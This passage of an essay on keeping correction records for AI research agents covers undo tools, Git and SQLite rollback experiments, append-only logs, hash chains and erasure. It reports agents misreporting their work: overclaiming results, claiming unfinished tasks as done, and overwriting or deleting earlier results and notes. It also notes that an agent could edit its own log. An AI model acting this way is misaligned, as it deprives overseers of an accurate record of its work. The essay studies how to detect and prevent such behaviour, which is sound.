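Only Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed the labels. He considered 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools. The paper describes this as an assisted review and does not claim independent agreement.

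The disagreement was greatest over the tools labelled restorable (R1), the label that matters most in practice because it would let an agent make changes without asking. Sufi reviewed all 31 and kept the label for only one, rating the other 30 as harder to reverse. The paper attributes the differences partly to assumptions about who might see a change and who can reverse it.

### Restoring a file and losing a colleague's edit

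Restoring even a complete backup can destroy evidence. Suppose a table correctly gives the weight of sample 7 as 10.24. On Monday an agent saves a copy of the file, then changes the weight to 10.42 by mistake. That afternoon a colleague adds a remark elsewhere in the table that sample 9 was cloudy. On Tuesday somebody notices the wrong weight and restores the saved copy, which deletes the remark about sample 9.

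Restoring the table from the saved copy corrects the weight but deletes the colleague's remark, which the copy never contained. A program that checks the restoration by comparing the table with that copy will find a match and miss the loss. If the colleague wrote the remark nowhere else, the restoration has destroyed an original observation.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation with short text files and three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restores the whole saved copy. The second is more cautious and restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, uses the saved copy to separate the agent's edit from later ones, so it can remove only the agent's edit.

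| What the colleague did after the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only an unchanged file | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| Edited a separate paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | File left as it was | Agent's edit removed, colleague's edit kept |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's edit lost | File left as it was | File left as it was |

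The outcomes were the same for all four test files, which differed in their characters and line endings. When a method leaves the file unchanged, the agent's mistake may remain, and a person has to decide what to do. That is reasonable when both edits affect the same line, since the colleague may already have corrected the weight.

YoloFS could run into a related problem if a colleague edits the original table while an agent works on its copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a commit as installing the agent's copy at the original path, but doesn't mention checking whether the original has changed in the meantime. The paper leaves conflicts between several agents' sessions to other systems.

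### Undoing a commit in the middle of a merge

The same team tested six tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program, in 16 scenarios. Git's soft reset, which moves a branch back to an earlier commit without changing the working files, correctly undid an agent's ordinary commit. But if a colleague had committed after the agent, going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's on it, though the colleague's file was still on disk.

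Waghmare and Sufi had classed committing as restorable, and they found another exception when a merge was in progress:

1. A developer starts merging a colleague's branch, and Git waits for the developer to finish the merge with a commit. In the meantime it keeps small marker files that identify the colleague's latest commit and hold a draft message.
2. The agent makes the commit. Git creates a merge commit with two parents, one from each branch, and deletes the marker files.
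3. Somebody undoes the agent's commit with a soft reset. The branch, the working files and the content marked for the next commit all return to their earlier state, but the marker files do not.

The project now looks just as it did before the agent acted, but Git has no record that a merge is under way. The next ordinary commit will include the colleague's work and have only one parent. Somebody reading the branch later would see the colleague's lines as the work of whoever made that commit. Fossil's developers object to rebase because it, too, leaves out a parent.

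The agent's merge commit still records both parents, and the reflog lists that commit until the entry expires. A developer who knew about the problem could therefore repair the merge. The experiment tested only the documented undo, and Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that every other method would fail.

A smaller loss occurred when the version of a file marked for the next commit differed from the version on disk. After the agent unmarked the file, marking it again picked up the version on disk. If somebody had marked a file containing 10.24 and then mistyped the number as 10.42 in the working file, marking the file again to undo the agent's action would mark 10.42 for the next commit.

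The SQLite tool for changing data made each change permanent before it returned, so a later `ROLLBACK`, the usual database command for cancelling unfinished changes, had nothing to cancel. The researchers had more success when they saved the old value first and reversed the change conditionally. In the weighing example, the command would set sample 7's weight back to 10.24 only if it was still 10.42. If somebody had changed the weight since, the command would leave the newer value in place.

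Undoing the creation of a table was also unsafe once somebody else had used the table. When the researchers deleted a table that the agent had created, they also deleted a row added later. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared only the starting and final states would have counted the deletion as a success.

These experiments show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers chose scenarios to test particular claims. In every case the colleague's change came after the agent's, so the experiments did not test simultaneous changes. The test program made all the backups and carried out the merges, so a laboratory that installed only the classifier would get labels and requests for approval but would have to provide the backups itself.

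### Rollback in research on persistent agents

Few researchers have worked on recovery. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, from a search that ran to June 2026. They found 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27, or 6 per cent of the total, that offered any kind of rollback, all from 2025 or later. No work in the collection reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

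The 27 works cover three different operations: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. According to the survey, work on the last is probably even rarer. The count of 27 is approximate. When a second person independently classified 236 of the surveyed works, the two sets of labels for what each work covered matched 82 per cent of the time, and some of those matches would occur by chance.

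The figure describes a selection of research, not the products people use. Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI and Cursor all offer some way to restore files, but the figure suggests that their developers have little published research to draw on about whether recovery works.

Rollback can also make an agent repeat itself. Suppose an agent emails a customer the 12.4 per cent error rate, and the user then restores the agent to a point before the email. The restored agent has no memory of sending it, so it may write a second email with slightly different wording, which the customer's mail system would probably not treat as a duplicate. Ding and colleagues describe a proposed remedy in which the system records irreversible effects and checks that record after a restoration. This works only if the rollback does not change the record.

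### Why undo does not replace a correction record

The best argument for relying on undo is that it preserves content that would otherwise disappear. In the error-rate example, the agent deleted its first script, and Git had no copy. YoloFS would have kept the script and the 12.4 per cent result in its store until the user's review. A user who looked at them then could have compared both results and both methods.

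What happens next depends on the user's decision.

| Action in YoloFS | Content of the real file | Versions the agent abandoned | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent returns to a snapshot | Unchanged | Kept | Kept, with a marker for the return |
| The user aborts the session | Unchanged | Deleted | Cleared |
| The user commits the changes | Replaced by the final version | Not stated | Not stated |

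*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains how a commit installs, moves or deletes each file, but neither it nor YoloFS's design page states whether the journal and the abandoned versions remain afterwards. Even if the journal survived, it would not contain the number 10.42. Its line for the correction lists the real file at that path as the previous backing, and after the commit that file contains 10.24.

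An undo system keeps the old version in case the new one is wrong, so there is little reason to keep the old one after the user accepts the change. A correction rule requires the old entry to survive because someone has accepted a new one in its place. If a weight recorded as 10.42 is correctly changed to 10.24, nobody will want to undo the change, but a reader may still need to know that an earlier calculation used 10.42.

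Aborting creates a different risk. Suppose a user asks an agent for an error rate, sees 12.4 per cent in the review, and aborts the session. The user then asks again with a different rule for duplicates and commits the new answer, 9.1 per cent. YoloFS would have no trace of the first result, although the session transcript might contain it for as long as the coding tool kept the transcript. FDA objected when Ava's analysts reported a passing result and left out the failing trial before it. Aborting would make a similar omission easy, even for a user who only meant to clean up.

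A successful undo can also hide a mistake from later readers. If someone restores the right weight in a table on Tuesday, the table doesn't show that the weight was wrongly listed as 10.42 on Monday, when someone else may have used it. The restoration is a correction too, so it needs its own record.

Neither system records why an agent made a change. YoloFS's journal lines for file changes contain paths and backings but no field for a reason, a time or a person. The agent's remark about the unusual linting tool was in its conversation, not the journal. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme requires a reason when somebody changes a tool's class for a particular system, but that reason explains why the agent may act without asking, not why the weight changed.

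A laboratory could still use YoloFS to start a correction record. Its journal and stored copies are ordinary files on the underlying disk, so the user could archive them before committing or aborting. The archive would also need the original of every file the agent changed, because the journal only points to it. The user would then add the reason, a name and the date, and keep the archive somewhere the agent cannot write.

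## Systems in which agents correct by adding to the record

A laboratory that archived YoloFS's journal would still have to write down the reasons for each change. K-Dense BYOK, an open-source research assistant that runs on the researcher's own computer, records both actions and reasons from the start. Its agent, Kady, writes a notebook of what it concluded and why, and the application writes a separate log of what Kady did.

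Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, keep the two apart because a log written by the agent itself would be poor evidence of what it had done. In an earlier study they ran nine models on scientists' requests. The most common fault was overclaiming, which AI judges found in 31.4 per cent of assessments.

### Corrections in the notebook

Each notebook entry is a hypothesis, method, observation, decision or note. It can include code, a confidence level and the locations of the files it relies on. To correct an entry, Kady adds a new one that replaces it. The notebook keeps the original with a line through it and links the two entries, so a reader can find either one from the other. The two pairs of hardness values in APS ELN had no such link.

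Conclusions can change in the same way. Each observation is linked to a hypothesis as supporting, refuting or neutral, and the hypothesis takes its status from the most recent link that is not neutral. Suppose Kady's hypothesis is that more than one customer record in ten contains an error. The count of 12.4 per cent supports it and the later count of 9.1 per cent refutes it, so the status changes to "refuted" while both counts stay readable. Because the status depends on the order of the links and not on the quality of the observations, one careless observation at the end of a project would outweigh ten careful ones before it.

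The researcher's comments go into a separate file, so they never alter what the agent wrote. Brueckner and colleagues do not describe a required field for the reason behind a correction. Kady can explain a correction in the new entry, but it could also replace an entry without explanation, which section 58.130(e) would not allow in a safety study.

### The log of actions and files

Every tool call adds one line to a plain text file in the project folder. The line records the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files the call read and wrote. It also includes a hash of each file's contents, which Brueckner and colleagues call a fingerprint. The application never changes or removes earlier lines.

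An editing tool names the file it changes, but a shell command may not. The application therefore compares the working folder before and after each command, and labels every link between an action and a file:

- **Observed** means that the tool named the file, or that the comparison found a change which no neighbouring action could have caused.
- **Inferred** means that the comparison found a change but a neighbouring action might have caused it.
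- **Declared** means that only the model's statement connects the action to the file. The application never upgrades this label.

These labels would have helped in the case of the resets every ten minutes, where the user inferred that Claude Code was responsible but reported it as an observation.

The fingerprints also show when a notebook entry no longer matches the file it cites. The application reports each file as current, stale or unverified, and flags any citation older than the file's latest version. If Kady writes an entry about the result file while it contains 12.4 per cent, then overwrites the file with 9.1, readers of the entry will see that the file has changed since.

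The log does not keep the old file. Its contents survive only if they also appear in the notebook or in the tool's inputs, and the log shortens any inputs longer than 4 KB. A small edit that replaces 12.4 with 9.1 would fit within this limit, but a long script that rebuilds a table would not. Nobody can reconstruct the old file from its fingerprint, but the fingerprint can confirm a correct guess. If the owner thinks the old file contained exactly "62 of 500 (12.4%)", hashing that text will show whether it did.

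### What the log can miss

The application looks for changes in a file's size or modification time, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both. For example, correcting 10.42 to 10.24 leaves the size the same, and some copying tools preserve the modification time. It can also miss what a command wrote if the command finishes before the first survey of the folder is complete.

Work done on rented cloud machines does not yet appear in the log. When Kady hands work to a helper agent, the application reconstructs the helper's actions afterwards, but misses any helpers that the first one started. The log also omits random seeds and the versions of Python and its libraries. Brueckner and colleagues call this the central gap, because readers can see which files a script used but not what they would need to run it again.

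A more serious weakness of the log as a correction record is that Kady may be able to change it. Kady has no tool for writing to the log, but it can run shell commands with the researcher's permissions, and the log is an ordinary file in the project folder. The paper describes nothing that would stop such a command from editing the log. A laboratory could run the agent under a separate account without access to the log, or copy each new line to another machine.

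K-Dense compared its software, K-Dense BYOK, with two commercial platforms on 20 research tasks. A single AI judge scored how well others could trace and repeat the work, giving K-Dense BYOK 64.5 per cent, Biomni Lab 38.3 and Claude Science 26.0. All four authors work for the company, and the judge could tell which platform had produced which files. The scores come from the files each platform delivered. Brueckner and colleagues state that they did not test the notebook or the log, so the comparison gives no evidence on whether a reader can use the notebook to find and understand a correction.

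### What a hash chain can prove

The title of *K-Dense BYOK* describes the notebook as "hash-chained", although the paper does not explain how. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries, H is the hash function and + means joining two pieces of text, then:

h₁ = H(e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁ + e₂)
h₃ = H(h₂ + e₃)

Suppose e₁ records the rate of 12.4 per cent, e₂ corrects it to 9.1, and e₃ records that the agent sent a report. If somebody later changes 12.4 to 9.1 in e₁, that entry no longer matches h₁. They can recalculate h₁, but then h₂ is wrong, and correcting h₂ makes h₃ wrong. Anyone who kept a copy of the original h₃ elsewhere will see that the new one differs. The small software library *waxseal* keeps such a chain for agents' logs. According to its documentation, the chain reveals any edit, deletion, insertion or reordering.

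That protection depends on the reader having an earlier hash from outside the log. Somebody who controls the whole log can change e₁ and recalculate every later hash to produce a valid chain. Deleting e₃ also leaves a valid chain of two entries. Another small project, *arcaeon ledger*, therefore adds an outside witness that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. With an hourly witness, somebody could still rewrite entries made since its last record without detection.

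Git works on the same principle, because a commit's identifier depends on its parent's identifier. When the agent amends the commit containing 12.4 per cent, Git calculates a new identifier, and the branch still passes every integrity check. The owner can detect the change only by knowing the old identifier. An agent could provide it with almost no effort by quoting the commit's identifier whenever it reports a result, which would leave a separate record in the owner's inbox.

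Signatures add evidence of who vouched for a log and when. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system that signs the record of an agent's whole session, obtains a trusted timestamp and enters the record in an append-only log. The system detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. But whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will reveal that it is false.

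A chain cannot show that the record includes every event. In its tests, NovaFabric captured every expected model call but only about 65 per cent of the evidence streams listed in the test scenarios. A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. If the agent miscounts and records 72 errors, the chain will preserve the wrong count.

Chains can also produce false alarms. The waxseal documentation describes a company that began including more fields in each hash without marking which entries used the new format. Every older entry then failed its check, as if somebody had tampered with the entire history.

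### When a correction counts as finished

Keeping a record unaltered does not ensure that the corrections in it worked. In *TRACE*, Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026) draw on studies of how software teams work to propose five principles for research teams that use AI agents. Under one of them, "evaluate corrections", an error stays open until somebody has tested the fix against the original problem.

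The TRACE-OS software gives each error an identifier and a state. Fixing the error changes its state to "fixed". The state becomes "verified" only after a recheck, recorded with its criterion, method, outcome, checker and limits. If the error affected several outputs, each one must pass its own recheck. In one example, a table in an appendix uses the wrong denominator, and the same code builds other tables in the paper. Correcting only that table and closing the issue would leave the others wrong.

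An agent's error may also come from its standing instructions. Suppose the agent is instructed to count errors in "all records". Correcting the figure from 12.4 to 9.1 per cent leaves that instruction in place, so next month's count will include duplicates again. Under the TRACE rule, somebody must also correct the instruction, and the error stays open until a later count under the new instruction excludes the duplicates.

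TRACE-OS copies the user's instructions from Claude Code and Codex transcripts into the project's records. The instructions can therefore outlast Claude Code's transcripts, which are kept for 30 days by default. If an agent approves its own work, TRACE-OS labels the approval as self-review.

Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite have used the prototype in their own projects and shown it in workshops, but the trial comparing teams with and without it has yet to take place. The boundaries between their principles are also uncertain. When they repeated the grouping with a second language model, only 32 per cent of the practices first listed under "evaluate corrections" stayed there. This weakens the claim that the software literature divides naturally into these five principles, but the case for rechecking a correction does not depend on that claim.

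### Finding work that used the old value

Rechecking every affected output requires knowing which outputs used the wrong value. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes MATRIX, a prototype that records which version of each fact or policy a piece of work relied on. When a new version replaces an old one, MATRIX uses these records to find the work that relied on the old one, marks it as stale and issues tasks to replace it. The old version and the stale work remain in an append-only log.

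Salas tested this on a simulated six-task process for approving a new supplier. After an agent had finished all six tasks, a change to a privacy policy altered the evidence required for one of them. A comparison system had no dependency links, so it repeated all six tasks, while MATRIX repeated only the affected one. Over three runs, the comparison system repeated 18 tasks and MATRIX repeated three. Both ended with up-to-date work.

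The test supplied both the policy change and the links, so it shows what complete links can save but not whether a system would find the links itself. Suppose the owner has used the 12.4 per cent rate to estimate that 2,480 of 20,000 records need repair. With 40 errors in 440 records, the estimate falls to 1,818. If the budget lists the error rate among its inputs, MATRIX could mark the budget as stale. But the owner may also have a chart of new customers per month, drawn directly from the data file. The chart also includes the duplicates, but a search that starts from the error rate will miss it because the chart doesn't use that rate. A search that starts from the data file would find both the budget and the chart.

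In another of Salas's tests, the agent claimed to have finished a task without the required evidence. The comparison system accepted the claim in all three runs, although the agent had reviewed its own plan beforehand. MATRIX rejected the claim, listed the missing evidence, and closed the task after a valid second attempt. It kept both the failed and successful attempts on record, as a laboratory keeps a struck entry beside its replacement.

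Salas wrote these small tests for his own system, with the same case repeated three times. They show that the mechanism can work, but not how often real workflows would benefit.

### The error-rate correction in full

The original agent replaced the result file, amended the commit, deleted the first script and cleared its notes. Using the parts described above, it could have left the following correction record instead.

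| Part of the record | Content | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Old entry | 62 errors in 500 records (12.4%), with the first script | Stored copies |
| New entry | 40 errors in 440 records (9.1%), with the second script | Stored copies |
| Dates | First result saved on 3 March at 10:12, new result at 11:05 | The harness's log |
| Made by | The agent, with its model version and session identifier | The harness's log |
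| Person responsible | The project's owner, by name | The owner |
| Stated reason | "60 records share a customer number with another record. I left them out." | The agent |
| Evidence for the reason | A list of the 60 records, each beside the record it duplicates; 22 of the 60 contain errors | The second script |
| Rejected alternative | Matching by name and date of birth: 37 errors in 426 records (8.7%) | The agent's notes and a stored test run |
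| Open question | Do records with different timestamps count as duplicates? | The agent's notes |
| Work that used 12.4% | A message to the owner and the repair budget | The transcript and the owner |
| Recheck | Not yet done | A person other than the agent |

The right-hand column separates what somebody observed from what the agent claimed. The stored copies and the harness's log show that the figure changed and that the second script left out 60 records, but not why. The agent's explanation is a claim, and Brueckner and colleagues cite earlier research that found models' accounts of their own reasoning to be unreliable. A reader can check the explanation against the list of 60 records, as the analyst's note could be checked against the balance printout.

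A colleague can now test the reason given for the correction. Running the first script on the 60 omitted records should give 22 errors, which would explain the whole fall from 62 to 40. The colleague then checks some of the pairs. If both records in a pair have the same name, address and order, the reason holds. If they share a customer number but have different names, the faulty import mentioned earlier may have assigned the number wrongly. In that case the correction is a mistake, even though every recorded figure is accurate. The colleague would add a third entry that restores 12.4 per cent and leave the 9.1 per cent entry readable.

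The agent has to write only one reason, one question and an account of the method it rejected. Programs can fill in most of the rest of the record, which also gives the agent fewer chances to misreport it.

### The same correction for each kind of object

| Object | How to correct it | What connects old and new | What could still remove the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Save a new version and make the old one read-only | The correction record names both | A user who can change permissions or delete the folder |
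| Commit | Add a follow-up commit on a protected branch | The log message names the old commit | A squash merge, or an administrator who lifts the protection |
| Generated output | Save it under a new run number with its inputs | The new run names the run it replaces | A clean-up of old runs |
| Working note | Add a new note and mark the old one as superseded | A link in each direction | A memory system that merges or prunes entries |

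For a large data file, the agent can leave the original untouched and keep a short list of corrections. Each line gives the record, the field, the old value, the new value and the reason. The analysis script reads the original file and applies the corrections. Anyone can recover the old results by running the script without the corrections, or with only those made before a certain date.

In Git, `git revert` creates a new commit that undoes an earlier one and leaves the earlier one in the history. The default message identifies the undone commit, but somebody has to add the reason. Reverting suits a change that should never have been made. In the error-rate example, reverting would remove the result file, so an ordinary follow-up commit with the new figure is better.

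On a protected branch, the server rejects force pushes and deletion. On a plain Git server, an administrator can get the same effect for all branches with the settings `receive.denyNonFastForwards` and `receive.denyDeletes`. The protection covers only commits that have reached the server, so an agent should push a result before reporting it. The agent's account should not have permission to change these settings.

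A numbered output needs enough information for somebody to repeat it or see why they cannot. A calculation needs the hash of the input file, the script and the library versions. If the output depends on a random sample or a language model's judgments, the agent should save those too. The agent writes each run to a new folder, and a report cites the run number, so "run 1" always refers to the count of 62.

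For working notes, the harness can keep the superseded note in storage and load only the current one, which links to the correction record.

### Storage and review time

Keeping every version of the files that people read costs little. Suppose an agent makes 300 edits a day to files that average 20 KB, and the laboratory saves a complete copy of the file after each edit. The copies take up 6 MB a day, or 1.5 GB over 250 working days. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing one year's versions for ten years costs $3.60.

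Keeping full copies of large data files is expensive. An agent that rewrites a 5 GB dataset 20 times a day produces 25,000 GB of copies in a year, and storing them for ten years would cost $60,000 at the same price. The storage objection is reasonable here if the only alternative to overwriting is saving a full copy each time. A list of corrections avoids most of the cost, because the laboratory stores the dataset once and each correction takes up a few hundred bytes.

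Reading the records is a bigger burden. If an agent makes 300 corrections in a day and a person spends one minute on each, the review takes five hours. Checking a random sample would miss too many errors. If three of the 300 corrections are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has only about a 19 per cent chance of seeing any of them.

A laboratory can record every correction and review only those that matter most: changes to original observations, to figures already reported, and to anything that other work depends on. Dependency links make this selection easier. TRACE-OS lists the work still waiting for a person's decision, so that nobody mistakes unreviewed work for accepted work. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite intend this to slow the project to a speed at which people can pay attention. People who use agents to save time may see that as a drawback.

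Programs could also reject incomplete correction records before a person sees them, but a badly written rule can create more work than it saves. Salas wrote a test for whether a packet of policy documents was complete, then applied it to 30 packets prepared without knowledge of the test. It rejected all 23 incomplete packets, but also all seven complete ones. A revised version, tried on a different set, accepted only three of 20 complete packets. A laboratory that required a "reason" field in a fixed format might similarly reject good explanations and accept uninformative ones such as "fixed error".

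### Removing personal data and secrets

Sometimes the law requires old content to be erased. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for example when an organisation no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. Exceptions include data that a law requires the organisation to keep, data needed for legal claims, and data used in scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. A laboratory may therefore have grounds to keep the raw data of a safety study, but it would be harder to justify keeping a customer's name that an agent had copied into its working notes by mistake.

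A system with a no-erasure rule needs a procedure for such cases, and Brueckner and colleagues do not describe one for K-Dense BYOK. Personal data could enter its notebook in any observation. Its log stores the inputs of each tool call, so it could contain a password the agent typed into a command. The researcher can edit both files by hand, but the edit would leave no sign that anything was missing.

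When a password leaks, the urgent step is to replace it, because copies may already exist in clones, transcripts and backups, and no clean-up is certain to reach them all. Once the old password no longer works, the owner may be able to leave the record as it is. Personal data is a harder problem because a patient cannot change their name or diagnosis so easily.

Removing text from a Git history means rewriting the commit that introduced it and every later commit, which gives them all new identifiers. Any correction record that cites an old identifier then no longer matches a commit in the new history, so the owner should keep a list matching old identifiers to new ones.

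Deleting an entry also breaks a hash chain calculated directly from the entries. A small change to the design avoids this. For entry number n, the system chooses a random value rₙ, stores it with the entry eₙ, and calculates the chain in two steps:

dₙ = H(rₙ + eₙ)
hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + dₙ)

To remove the entry, the owner deletes eₙ and rₙ and keeps dₙ. The chain still passes its check, because hₙ depends only on dₙ and the previous hash. The random value prevents people from guessing what the owner removed. Without it, someone who suspected an entry was just a four-digit PIN could hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match.

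The owner replaces the removed content with a dated notice. Suppose that on 2 April a customer asks for erasure. The data file has two records of the customer, both with an error. The notice could read: "Removed two records of one customer from the data file, at the customer's request. Both contained an error, and one duplicated the other." It would also name the person who decided and the person who checked, but not the customer.

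After the removal, the first script finds 60 errors in 498 records (12.0 per cent), and the second finds 39 in 439 (8.9 per cent). Someone who reran the scripts without knowing about the removal could not reproduce either reported rate and might suspect tampering. The notice lets that person add the two records back into the totals and get the reported 12.4 and 9.1 per cent.

It cannot replace the records as evidence, because nobody can now check that they contained errors or that one duplicated the other. If a colleague later doubts the method of finding duplicates, they can't test it on this pair. The more records a customer's request or a leak affects, the less of the original correction a reader can verify.

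The statement in the notice could be false, since someone could cite "personal data" to hide an unwelcome test result. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has NovaFabric sign a statement that it removed a secret, without revealing the secret. With a repaired set of rules, the system removed all 14 planted types of credential and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. The signature makes later changes to the statement detectable, but it cannot prove that the missing text was a secret. Somebody with no stake in the result should therefore read the content before the owner deletes it, and the owner should remove only the name or password from the entry.
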